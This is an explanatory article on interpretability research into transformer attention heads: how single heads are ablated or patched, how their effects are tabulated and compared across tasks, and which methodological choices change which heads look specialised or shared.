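# Visualising and classifying attention heads by their effects across tasks

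## Attention heads and the idea of comparing them across tasks

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models. It moves information from some positions in a text to others. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) reports 192 heads in Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a small open model, and more than 36,000 across the 37 models whose heads visitors can browse on the website Neuronpedia. One common way to study what individual heads do is to remove each one in turn, measure how much worse the model becomes at several tasks, and then plot or group the heads by the results. A head whose removal hurts only arithmetic appears to specialise in arithmetic, while one whose removal hurts every task appears to serve a more general purpose. Whether these interpretations are correct depends a good deal on which tasks the researchers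 chose and how they removed the heads.

### From text to next-token scores

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words usually get one token each, and longer ones get several. In Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, "interpretability" becomes "interpret" plus "ability", and the year 1776 becomes "1" plus "776". Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) give these examples in *HeadVis*. They found a head that attends between such fragments and also does other, unrelated jobs.

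The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), which is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is a running total that each layer reads from and adds its output to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all the layers communicate through it. A typical layer consists of a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a block of simple artificial neurons. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes MLP layers as processing information within one position and attention layers as moving it between positions.

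After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at each position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit makes that token more likely to come next. Without attention, the logits could depend only on the current token, and the model could learn little more than which tokens often follow it, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A model can therefore use earlier text only through its attention heads.

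The heads in one layer run in parallel, and the layer's output is the sum of their outputs. The original description of the transformer obscures this, because it stacks the heads' results and multiplies them by a single large matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head and showed that the two descriptions are equivalent. Because each head adds a separate term to the sum, an experimenter can delete one head's term without changing those of the other heads in the layer.

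### Where a head attends and what it writes

A head consists of two separate computations. The query-key part determines where the head attends. At each position, the head computes a query vector from the residual stream and compares it with a key vector from every position up to and including the current one. The better the match, the larger the weight on that position, and the weights add up to 1. Researchers call the resulting grid of weights the attention pattern.

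The value-output part decides what the head writes. The head computes a value vector at each position, averages these vectors using the attention weights, and maps the average back into the residual stream. With x_i for the residual stream at position i, and leaving out a scaling factor:

- attention weight from i to j: A_ij = softmax over j of (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j)
- output of the head at i: W_O W_V Σ_j A_ij x_j

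The W's are matrices learned in training, and softmax turns a row of match scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The query and key matrices appear only in the first line, and the value and output matrices only in the second. Two heads can therefore attend to the same token and produce quite different outputs from it.

Elhage and colleagues point out that, because of this separation, if a single head in a one-layer model raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The head can link "keep" to the current word and to the next word, but it cannot make one link depend on the other.

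### An induction head on the sequence A B … A

The best-studied type of head is the induction head, which continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", where the natural continuation is "sat". If "cat" is A and "sat" is B, the text has the form A B … A, and the model has to produce B. This takes two heads in different layers.

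The earlier one is a previous-token head. At each position, it attends to the token one step back and records that token's identity in the residual stream. At "sat", for example, it records that the previous token was "cat".

The induction head is in a later layer and acts at the second "cat", where its query encodes "cat". Because of what the previous-token head wrote, its keys encode the token *before* each position. The best match is therefore the position of "sat", and the induction head attends to it. The value-output part then copies the attended token by raising its score, so "sat" becomes more likely as the next token. According to Elhage and colleagues, if the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the first token of the text and does nothing.

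Induction heads don't rely on the meaning of particular words. Elhage and colleagues fed their two-layer model a string of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are useless, and the induction heads still attended to the right tokens. Olsson and colleagues used this test to define an induction head as one that, on a repeated random sequence, attends to tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token, and whose output raises the score of the token it attends to.

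Large models contain looser versions of induction heads. Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that, at the word "gleam" in a poem, attends to the line break after "dream". The query-key part matches on the "ee" sound instead of an identical token, and the value-output part copies the line break as a literal induction head would.

### Why removal is better evidence than a picture

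Attention patterns are easy to draw, as lines between words or as a heat map, but they are incomplete explanations of what a head does. A large weight shows where a head reads but is a poor guide to how much that reading matters. Some heads place most of their weight on a default token when they have nothing to match, and because the value vector there is small, they move almost no information. Patterns also don't show how heads depend on each other. The induction head's pattern shows the second "cat" attending to "sat", but not that the match depends entirely on another head in an earlier layer.

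In 2019, researchers debated whether attention weights explain a model's output, mostly using text classifiers that predate large language models. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) reports that randomly shuffling a model's attention weights often barely changes its output. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) deleted the item with the highest attention weight and reran the classifier. The predicted class stayed the same in more than 84% of test cases on each of four datasets. High-weight items did tend to matter more than randomly chosen ones, so Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy but not worthless guide to importance. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) summarises a direct reply, which argued that the substitute weights in these experiments performed less reliably than the learned ones, so nobody had proved that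 attention cannot explain anything.

Ablation sidesteps the argument by intervening. In its simplest form, the experimenter runs the model on a set of prompts, then runs it again on the same prompts with one head's output set to zero. The head is the only thing the experimenter has changed, so any difference in the answers is a consequence of removing it. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, write the effect of head h on task T as

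Δ_h T = Acc_T(M) − Acc_T(M∖{h}),

where M is the model, M∖{h} is the model without the head, and Acc_T is the fraction of correct answers on T. If accuracy falls from 80% to 68%, the effect is 12 percentage points. A positive effect means that the head helps, and a negative one means that the model does better without it. (Zero is not the only possible replacement value, and the choice can change the numbers.)

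An effect of this kind is causal, but it shows only how much removing a head harms performance, not what the head does. In the example above, removing the previous-token head should disrupt the copying about as much as removing the induction head, although the two heads have different functions. A small effect is also ambiguous, because the head may contribute nothing or another head may perform the same function.

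### The effect table

Repeating the measurement for every head and every task gives an effect table, with one row per head, one column per task, and the head's effect on the task in each cell. For Qwen 3.5 0.8B and six tasks, the table has 1,152 cells.

Most research on comparing heads addresses some version of three questions about such a table. The first is which heads are specialised, meaning that they have a large effect on one task and small effects on the rest. The second is which heads are shared, meaning that they have large effects on two or more tasks. Bair and colleagues use "universal heads" for an extreme kind of shared head whose removal damages many tasks at once. The third is whether the rows fall into groups, so that a few typical profiles describe most of the heads, or vary gradually with no clear boundaries.

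These labels depend on which tasks are used as columns. A head that matters for arithmetic and for none of five other tasks counts as specialised, but a seventh task might depend on it just as heavily. Luger and colleagues looked at heads over a broad sample of text and say that a head's overall behaviour rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

### Pruning, naming and comparing

Researchers first measured the effects of individual heads to find out whether models need them all. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, took a trained English-to-French translation model and zeroed its heads one at a time. The encoder, the half of the model that reads the source sentence, had 96 self-attention heads. Removing a head caused a statistically significant change in translation quality in only 8 cases, and half of those changes were improvements. When they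 removed many heads together, they could take out about 20% of the heads in the translation model, and about 40% in the language model BERT, before performance dropped sharply. They also repeated the single-head removals on a second dataset for each model, and the two sets of effects correlated at above 0.5. These results form a table of head effects with one column per dataset, though both columns cover the same task on different kinds of text.

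In the same month, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) asked in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* what the important heads were doing. In the encoders of their translation models, they found heads that attend to the neighbouring word, heads that follow a grammatical relation such as verb to object, and one head in the first layer that attends to the rarest words in the sentence. They then pruned 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English–Russian model, which lowered its BLEU score by only 0.15. BLEU is a standard measure of translation quality, on which the models of the time scored 30 or 40. The positional and grammatical heads were the last to be pruned. The 0.15 drop is not comparable with results from plain ablation, however, because Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder while they pruned it, so the remaining heads could adapt.

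From 2021, research shifted from how many heads a model needs to how particular heads work. That year, Elhage and colleagues named the induction head while studying toy models with one or two layers and no MLPs. Olsson and colleagues followed with more than 50,000 head ablations in 34 models, and argued that induction heads might account for most of a model's ability to use earlier text. They graded their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only correlational for large ones. Bair and colleagues list heads that other groups have since named, including ones for retrieving facts from long documents, for arithmetic and for safety behaviour. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) adds "retrieval-transition heads" and compares the damage from masking them with that from masking random heads.

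After studies of single behaviours had named many heads, the obvious next step was to test the same heads on several behaviours. Bair and colleagues worked with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and report that zeroing as few as five heads can cut performance on a target skill such as mathematics by up to 60%, while unrelated tasks hardly suffer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) identified the components that matter most for each of six tasks in five models. Removing a task's own components hurt that task only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's did, or 5.4 points with a different method of selecting the components. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Li and Subramani's sets mix attention heads with whole MLP blocks, and the MLP blocks account for much of the overlap between tasks. But some heads were also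 common to all the tasks in one Llama model, and these few heads had general-purpose roles.

The answer matters outside interpretability research. People who prune models want to know which heads they can remove. The speedup is modest; Michel and colleagues ran BERT up to 17.5% faster by removing half its heads, though removing that many also lowers accuracy. People who edit models want heads that they can adjust without side effects. *Head Pursuit* (2025) reports that negating selected heads in language and vision-language models harms the targeted task, and that strengthening them makes the model produce more of a chosen attribute, e.g. colours or sentiments. Anyone monitoring a model through a few heads would also be assuming that those heads belong to only one behaviour. Li and Subramani identify model editing and safety interventions as applications where this kind of modularity is assumed.

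## Choosing the tasks and laying out the effect table

The choice of tasks partly determines which heads count as specialised and which as shared. A head may look specialised because the table lacks a related task, or shared because two otherwise different tasks have the same answer format or one step in common. For example, a chemistry exam and a law exam, both multiple choice, could share heads that select an answer letter regardless of the subject.

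A head that seems specific to one task may turn out to matter for others once related tasks are tested. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) gives an example from contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to reuse words from earlier in the prompt even when they are irrelevant. After "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", for instance, the score for "Tokyo" goes up. Earlier researchers had found heads whose removal reduces this tendency and described them as largely specific to one relation, such as country and capital. Zheng and Shi searched Llama-3.1-8B for the 80 most useful heads to remove for each of 19 relations, and then for a mixture of all of them. Of the 80 heads in the mixed set, 75 also appeared in at least one single-relation set. On average, a single-relation set shared 33 heads with the mixed set, compared with about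 6 expected by chance. Each single-relation set still worked best on its own relation, less well on similar relations and worst on unrelated ones.

### The question and the control tasks

Which similarities between tasks matter depends on the question under study. Testing whether a model has heads for arithmetic requires a control task with numbers in the prompt and the answer but no calculation, such as copying the second number in a list. A head that affects addition and copying equally probably isn't an addition head. Another useful control keeps the calculation but changes the format, for example by writing the numbers as words.

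It also helps to include a task unrelated to the others. Li and Subramani point out that overlap between two similar tasks is ambiguous, because the common components may carry out a shared method or may be needed for everything the model does. In their data, even addition and school science questions had many components in common, but addition was the only task that also had clearly separate ones. Removing the components that appeared only in addition's set lowered accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

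Attention heads alone may separate tasks better than sets that also include MLP blocks, such as Li and Subramani's. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that similar tasks shared many heads, while unrelated tasks often used different ones. When only the prompt style changed, a task kept 73% of its heads on average.

### Accuracy, score differences and loss

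The next choice is what to measure. Accuracy is easy to interpret, but it changes only when an answer flips between right and wrong.

The difference in token scores is more sensitive. If ℓ(y) is the model's logit for token y, then

M = ℓ(correct answer) − ℓ(wrong answer).

A third option is the loss, −log p(correct answer), where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. It doesn't require a specified wrong answer, so it also works on ordinary text. However, a change in any token's score affects the loss, because softmax divides the exponential of the correct token's score by the sum of the exponentials of all tokens' scores. That sum cancels in M, which Zheng and Shi use because ablation can shift probability to unrelated words. But M can miss real damage. If removing a head makes the model answer "the" instead of a name, the difference between the two names' scores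 may hardly change.

These measures can disagree about whether a model does a task at all. In indirect object identification, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, ranks the right name above all other tokens only 13% of the time. It ranks the right name above the wrong one 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. These results are surprisingly poor, because GPT-2 small is the model in which researchers first worked out how this task is done, and they reported that it does the task well.

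The measure also affects which heads look shared. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) compared the heads that matter for translating gendered words across several datasets and languages. Heads selected by attention weights overlapped heavily, while heads selected by the accuracy gained from modifying each one overlapped much less.

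### Floor and ceiling effects

Accuracy is least informative when a task is very easy or very hard for the model. Suppose a head adds exactly 1 to the score difference between the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer on every prompt in three tasks. The model is right whenever this difference is above zero.

| Task | Score differences with the head | Accuracy with the head | Accuracy without it |
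|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | evenly spread from 2 to 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Medium | evenly spread from −1 to 3 | 75% | 50% |
| Hard | evenly spread from −6 to −2 | 0% | 0% |

Measured by accuracy, the head specialises in the medium task, although it contributes the same amount to all three.

*Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) contains an example of a floor effect. The researchers suppressed the heads they had linked to mathematical reasoning in six models that take both images and text, then tested the models on visual arithmetic questions. Accuracy fell from 94% to 0% in one Qwen model and from 93% to 13% in one InternVL model. Two Gemma models started at 14%; one stayed there and the other fell to 13%. This does not show that the Gemma models lack mathematical heads, because they had little accuracy to lose. The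 simplest precaution is to choose tasks on which the model scores well above chance and well below 100%, or to use score differences.

### Scaling by the baseline

Effects on different tasks are hard to compare if the model starts from different levels. A fall from 80% to 68% and a fall from 20% to 8% are both 12 points, but the model loses 15% of its accuracy in one case and 60% in the other. Li and Subramani divide by baseline accuracy when they test whether a task depends on its components. For a task with a fixed number of options, it makes sense to subtract the chance level too:

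scaled effect = (P(M) − P(M∖{h})) / (P(M) − P_chance),

where P is performance and M∖{h} is the model without head h. If accuracy on a two-option task falls from 60% to 55%, the model has lost half of what it had above chance. The drawback is that a small denominator turns small measurement errors into large effects.

Scaling can make a head that looks shared across tasks look specialised. Zheng and Shi divide the improvement from removing heads by the harm that the irrelevant sentence caused. In their example, removing the heads improves the score difference by 0.5 on each of two relations, but the harm was 0.5 on one and 2 on the other, so the scaled effects are 1 and 0.25. Both measures are valid. The raw effect is how much removing a head moves the scores, and the scaled effect is the share of the harm that the head accounts for. Zheng and Shi also leave out prompts on which the harm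 was below 0.5, which avoids dividing by numbers close to zero.

### Repeated prompts and error bars

An effect measured on a few prompts is an estimate. Suppose that an experimenter runs n prompts, and that removing the head turns b answers from right to wrong and c from wrong to right. Then

effect = (b − c)/n, with standard error ≈ √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

With 200 prompts, b = 16 and c = 4, the effect is 0.06 and the standard error is about 0.022, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.10. That may be enough evidence for a single head chosen in advance. But in a table with 1,152 cells, about 58 would have intervals that exclude zero by chance, even if no head had any effect.

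More prompts of the same kind won't help if the result depends on the template. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) studied indirect object identification with the two names in either order. The model also relied on a signal that marks the second item of a pair, but only when the correct name came second in the opening pair. A column based on one order would therefore describe only part of the task. Averaging over several templates and reporting how much the effect varies between them shows this dependence.

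### An effect table with six heads

This example uses an invented model with six heads and three tasks. Each effect is a fraction of the model's baseline performance on the task, so 0.60 means that removing the head reduces that performance by 60%. The effects are larger than most single heads would produce, to make the patterns easy to see.

| Head | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
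| h2 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| h3 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| h4 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| h5 | −0.25 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| h6 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On these three tasks, h1 specialises in A and h2 in B. Head h3 is shared, and it would also count as universal because removing it damages every task. Head h4 affects all three tasks about equally, but only slightly. The model does better on A and B without h5, so h5 is an opposing head, i.e. one that makes the correct answer less likely. Head h6 affects only A, so its profile looks like a specialist's, but an effect of 0.06 could be mostly noise.

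With only column A, nothing would distinguish h1 from h3 except size. With only B and C, h1 would look useless.

### One circuit on two tasks

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task. In 2023, a common criticism of circuit research was that each circuit might explain only one task. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested this on GPT-2 Medium with two tasks that look quite different. One was indirect object identification. In the other, the model has to give the colour of one of three objects listed in the prompt, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter. The prompt starts with a worked example, so the model always answers with one of the three colours.

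GPT-2 Medium preferred the right name on 100% of the name prompts, so accuracy would have hidden many moderate effects. Merullo and colleagues instead replaced a head's output with its output on a slightly different prompt, and measured the change in the score difference. They found that the model handles the names in three steps:

1. Induction heads and similar heads detect that one name occurs twice.
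2. Inhibition heads use this to mark the repeated name as one to avoid.
3. Mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

In the colour task, the early heads detect that the object in the question also appeared in the list. "Content gatherer" heads then collect information about which object the question is about. This directs the mover heads, which copy a colour at the end, towards the right colour instead of away from the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues took the top 2% of heads for each task and counted 25 of 32 (78%) as shared.

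The three inhibition heads were among those that differed. They were active on the colour task, but they spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the worked example, so their signal did not favour the right answer. Replacing their output improved the score difference by 1 to 3%. An effect table would show large positive effects for them on names and slightly negative ones on colours, so they would look like specialists in names.

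To test whether the inhibition heads could do the same job on colours, Merullo and colleagues forced them to attend to the two wrong colours. They did the same with a "negative mover" head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Together, these changes raised accuracy on the colour task from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover raised it to 78.1%.

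The change required the experimenters to know which colours were wrong, so it was not a practical improvement to the model. Pointing the negative mover at wrong answers was almost certain to help. The result for the inhibition heads is more informative because they work mainly through other heads. After the change, the mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the circuit for names. The inhibition heads were therefore capable of the same function on the second task, but looked specialised because they received a poor signal there.

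The 78% overlap is not typical. Merullo and colleagues already knew the colour task from earlier work and had noticed that it seemed to need a similar strategy to the name task. They also tested a task in which the model picks a plausible end year for a war. It shared only 3 of its 18 components with the name task, all of them induction heads that respond to repetition. When the model named capital cities, 4 of the 7 mover heads were the same as in the name and colour tasks, but only 4 of the 16 components overall, so the tasks shared little beyond a final copying step. The overlap between the name and colour tasks also shrank in larger models. Their ten most important heads had five in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although many heads in both lists were still mover heads.

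### Eight labels for steps in reasoning

A more ambitious approach is to start from a list of mental abilities and look for the heads behind each one. *Cognitive Mirrors* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) uses eight labels: retrieval, knowledge recall, semantic understanding, syntactic understanding, mathematical calculation, logical reasoning, inference and decision-making. GPT-4o broke questions into subquestions and labelled each one, and human annotators checked the results. This produced 570 main questions and 3,402 subquestions. In the paper's example, "What percent is 120 of 90?" becomes a request for the formula (knowledge recall), a question about which number is the whole (semantic understanding), a division (calculation) and a choice among the options (decision-making).

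The scores for heads did not come from ablation. Ma and colleagues recorded the output of every head while a model answered each subquestion, averaged it over up to five important words of the answer, and trained a small separate network to predict the label from these outputs. The predictions were right for 84% of test items from Llama-3.1-8B-instruct. The score of head j for label c is

I_j(c) = average of (∂ŷ_c/∂x_j) · x_j,

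where x_j is the head's output and ŷ_c is the network's score for the label. A high value means that the head's output helps the network to recognise the type of step. It does not mean that the language model needs the head for that step.

In Llama-3.1-8B-instruct, fewer than 7% of heads scored above 0.001 across the eight functions, and Ma and colleagues conclude that only a small set of heads contributes much. The paper's next sentence gives shares for single functions at a cut-off of 0.01, so one of the two cut-offs may be a misprint. The conclusion depends heavily on the cut-off. Inference has the smallest share of heads at 0.01, with 3.4%, but the second-largest set, with 139 heads, when Ma and colleagues cut each ranking where the scores level off. Together, these eight sets have 828 entries in a model with 1,024 heads, so either the sets overlap a lot or a large part of the model has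 a function.

Ma and colleagues then masked the chosen heads by multiplying their output by a small factor such as 0.001. They counted an answer as unaffected if it stayed similar enough to the model's original answer, so their "accuracy" measures how often answers stayed similar, not how often they were correct. On retrieval questions, masking random heads left 85% of answers unaffected, while masking retrieval heads left only 8% unaffected. Most other comparisons went the same way, but in Llama-3.2-3B, for example, masking the mathematical heads left 80% of mathematical answers unaffected, against 70% for random heads.

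A better check on the labels is to mask one function's heads and test a different function. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-instruct. COMET is a learned score of how close two texts are in meaning, and here it compares the answers before and after masking.

| Heads masked | Retrieval answers unaffected | Recall answers unaffected | Retrieval, COMET | Recall, COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 85% | 84% | 91 | 88 |
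| Retrieval | 8% | 33% | 45 | 72 |
| Knowledge recall | 75% | 38% | 87 | 57 |

Each set of heads matters most for its own function when the effect is measured with COMET. When it is measured by the count of unaffected answers, masking the retrieval heads damages knowledge recall slightly more than masking the recall heads does, so the retrieval heads look shared between the two functions. In Qwen3-8B, the sets look distinct on both measures. Ma and colleagues report no error bars, so the smaller differences are hard to judge. For example, strengthening the mathematical heads raised Llama-3.1-8B-instruct's score on school mathematics problems from 82 to 84, but the test had only 100 problems.

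The groups probably reflect the labels to a considerable extent. The network could only sort steps into the eight categories it was given, and each subquestion had exactly one label, although Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a real step may need several abilities. Some labels are also nearly synonyms. The instructions to GPT-4o describe both inference and logical reasoning as drawing conclusions from given information by logical rules, so it is not surprising that their heads ended up close together. The groups may also reflect the format of the answers. Answers to calculation steps are often bare numbers, so a head that responds to digits would help to identify those steps without calculating anything. The masking results show that many of the chosen heads matter to the model, but not that these eight categories are the right way to divide them. Repeating the analysis with different categories,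 or with numerical answers under every label, would test whether the same groups return.

Jiang and colleagues extended the method to models that process images, using a partly different set of eight functions and a separate classifier for each head. They checked that the subquestions for different functions did not differ systematically in phrasing or length, and averaged their masking results over five runs. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the classifiers identified a function with more than 90% accuracy for fewer than 7% of heads, and 18% of the heads with a function had more than one. Heads that appear in only one group may not be specialists. In tests on Qwen3-VL-8B, *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) found that removing heads selected in only one of two settings did no more damage than removing random heads from the same layers. However, these sets were small, and equally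 small sets of shared heads had no detectable effect either.

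## Measuring the effect of each head

After choosing the tasks, a researcher can fill in the effect table in several ways. The scores can be based on where a head attends, what it writes, what happens when its output is replaced, or its weights alone. These scores often rank heads differently.

### Attention-pattern scores

The cheapest scores measure how closely a head's attention matches an expected pattern. For induction heads, the usual test is the repeated random sequence described earlier. If N tokens are followed by an identical copy, an induction head at position i in the copy should attend to position i − N + 1. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, use 1,000 common tokens and define the induction score as the average attention weight on that position:

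I = 1/(N − 1) · Σ a_{i, i−N+1}, summed from i = N + 1 to 2N − 1,

where a_{i,j} is the attention weight from position i to position j. For the sequence A B C D E A B C D E, the score averages four weights: from the second A to the first B, from the second B to the first C, and so on. A perfect induction head scores 1. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the text scores less than 0.001.

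The formula contains only attention weights, so a head can score highly without copying what it attends to. To test whether high-scoring heads matter, Bajaj and colleagues gave eight models 500 random words followed by a repeat of one of them, and measured the probability of the word that had originally followed it. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this probability was 0.0042 with only the highest-scoring head removed and 0.0002 with the top 100 removed. Removing 100 random heads instead raised the probability in seven of the eight models. The score therefore identified heads that matter for this behaviour. However, most heads within a model had similar scores (model averages ranged from 0.26 to 0.54), so the score did not sharply separate a few induction heads from the rest.

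### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution measures how much a head's output adds directly to the score of the answer. The model computes a token's logit by multiplying the final residual stream by that token's vector. If o_h is the output of head h at the last position, and u_y is the vector for token y, then

DLA_h = o_h · (u_correct − u_wrong).

Most models rescale the residual stream just before this step, and researchers usually keep the scaling factor from the original run. Because an attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, the heads' scores add up to the layer's score. A single run of the model on a prompt gives every head's score.

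The formula leaves out everything that later layers do with the head's output. A previous-token head, for example, can score close to zero even though the induction head depends on it. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), which looked for the components behind wrong plus and minus signs in mathematical answers, reports both overestimates and underestimates. In a Phi model, the highest-scoring component was a head that, on one kind of problem, added 2.9 to the lead of the sign that the model wrote, and on another added 4.0. Removing the head changed the lead by only about 0.5, and this effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment. In a Gemma model, some late heads had scores of zero, yet removing them changed the lead because later MLP layers used their output. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) gives normalisation and nonlinear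 computation after the head as general reasons for such discrepancies.

Scores based on what a head writes aren't always better than scores based on where it attends. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) ranked the heads of Gemma-3-27B both ways and removed the top-ranked heads from each list. Removing the heads ranked highest by output did more damage when only a few were removed, but the ranking by attention led to more damage when many were.

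### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablation captures both a head's direct contribution and its effects through later layers. The three common replacements for the head's output are a vector of zeros (zero ablation), the head's average output over a set of reference prompts (mean ablation), and its output on another prompt (resample ablation).

Suppose a head always writes 3, plus 1 on task A and minus 1 on task B, and each unit adds 1 to the score difference between the right and the wrong answer. The head then writes 4 on A and 2 on B. The effects of removing it are:

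| Replacement | Effect on A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4 | 2 |
| Mean over both tasks (3) | 1 | −1 |
| Output on a prompt from the other task | 2 | −2 |
| Mean over the same task | 0 | 0 |

With zero ablation, the head is shared. With the mean over both tasks, it helps with A and opposes the right answer on B. With a separate mean for each task, it has no effect at all, because its output never varies within a task. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) expresses the difference by splitting a head's output on prompt x into a constant and a variable part:

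o_h(x) = μ_h + δ_h(x).

Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only δ_h(x).

The main objection to zero ablation is that zero may be an unnatural value. If a head always outputs a value near 3, later layers have learned to work with that value and may malfunction without it, even if it has nothing to do with the task. Li and Subramani note that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. Mean ablation reduces this risk, according to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026). But a constant contribution can be a real part of what a head does, and mean ablation hides it. *Thinking Sparks!* reports that the practical versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished between groups of heads, so the researchers used zero ablation. They treat a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads when nothing replaces them.

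Resample ablation uses only outputs that the head actually produces, but the replacement may carry information from the prompt it came from and push the model towards a particular wrong answer. Researchers also use similar names for different procedures. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), for example, "random ablation" means replacing a head's output with that of a different, randomly chosen head.

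The choice between zero and mean ablation sometimes makes little difference. Bair and colleagues ablated the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that were most important for school mathematics problems. Performance on these problems fell by 41% with zero ablation and 36% with mean ablation, and performance on simple arithmetic fell by 60% and 55% respectively. These differences between methods are within the variation between samples. However, these five heads have large effects, and the choice of method could still change how heads with small effects are ranked.

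Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They take two matched prompts with opposite answers, on which a component has the values a and a′. Let m be the midpoint of the two values and Δ = a′ − a. Replacing a with the value v then gives a "dose" of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes all information about which of the two prompts the model received, and −1 gives the component its value from the opposite prompt. In the example above, setting the head to its mean over both tasks is a dose of 0. Setting it to zero is a dose of −3 on task A, three times as far from the midpoint as a full swap. On task B it is a dose of +3, which exaggerates the difference between the tasks instead of removing it. Ahmad and colleagues found that mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average in their data, but the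 dose can be far from 0 on individual pairs, especially when a and a′ are close together. They conclude that the dose in all three standard methods depends on the data and is not chosen by the experimenter.

A programming mistake can matter more than any of these choices. An output matrix combines the results of all the heads in a layer. Some code tries to remove one head by setting a slice of the layer's output to zero after this step, when the slice already contains a mixture of every head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared this with the correct method, which zeroes the head's result before the heads are combined, on a copying task. The two sets of effects were essentially uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and no head was in the top five of both. With the correct method and log-probability as the measure, the ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on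 two separate sets of prompts (rank correlation 0.974).

Removing a head also changes where later heads attend, because their queries and keys depend on its output. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes a variant that prevents this. The researcher runs the intact model and records the attention weights, then removes the head while forcing every head to use the recorded weights. Any remaining effect comes through the values that later heads read and through the MLP layers. The paper reports similar results with and without this restriction. However, the restriction would hide the effect of interest in a circuit such as the induction circuit, where one head determines where another attends.

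### Activation patching

Activation patching also replaces a head's output, but the replacement is chosen to test what information the head carries. It takes three runs. In the example from *PatchLens* (2026), the first run uses "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and the second uses "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt with one internal value copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that value carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

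For indirect object identification, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, use a clean prompt that ends in "John gave a drink to", so that "Mary" is right. The corrupted prompt ends in "Mary gave a drink to", which makes "John" the right answer. A common way to score a head is to copy its output from the clean run into the corrupted run and calculate

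restored share = (M_patched − M_corrupted) / (M_clean − M_corrupted),

where M is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". If M is 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted one and −1.5 after patching, the head restores 25% of the difference. Tigges and colleagues generally prefer scores to probabilities here because they may be better at revealing heads that hinder the answer. If the model already gives "Mary" a probability near zero, such a head can hardly lower it further.

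Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts about John and Mary should be completed with a name, so patching a head that recognises this would have no effect, even if the model couldn't do the task without that head. Patching the same head could have a large effect with a different corrupted prompt, such as one that should be completed with a place.

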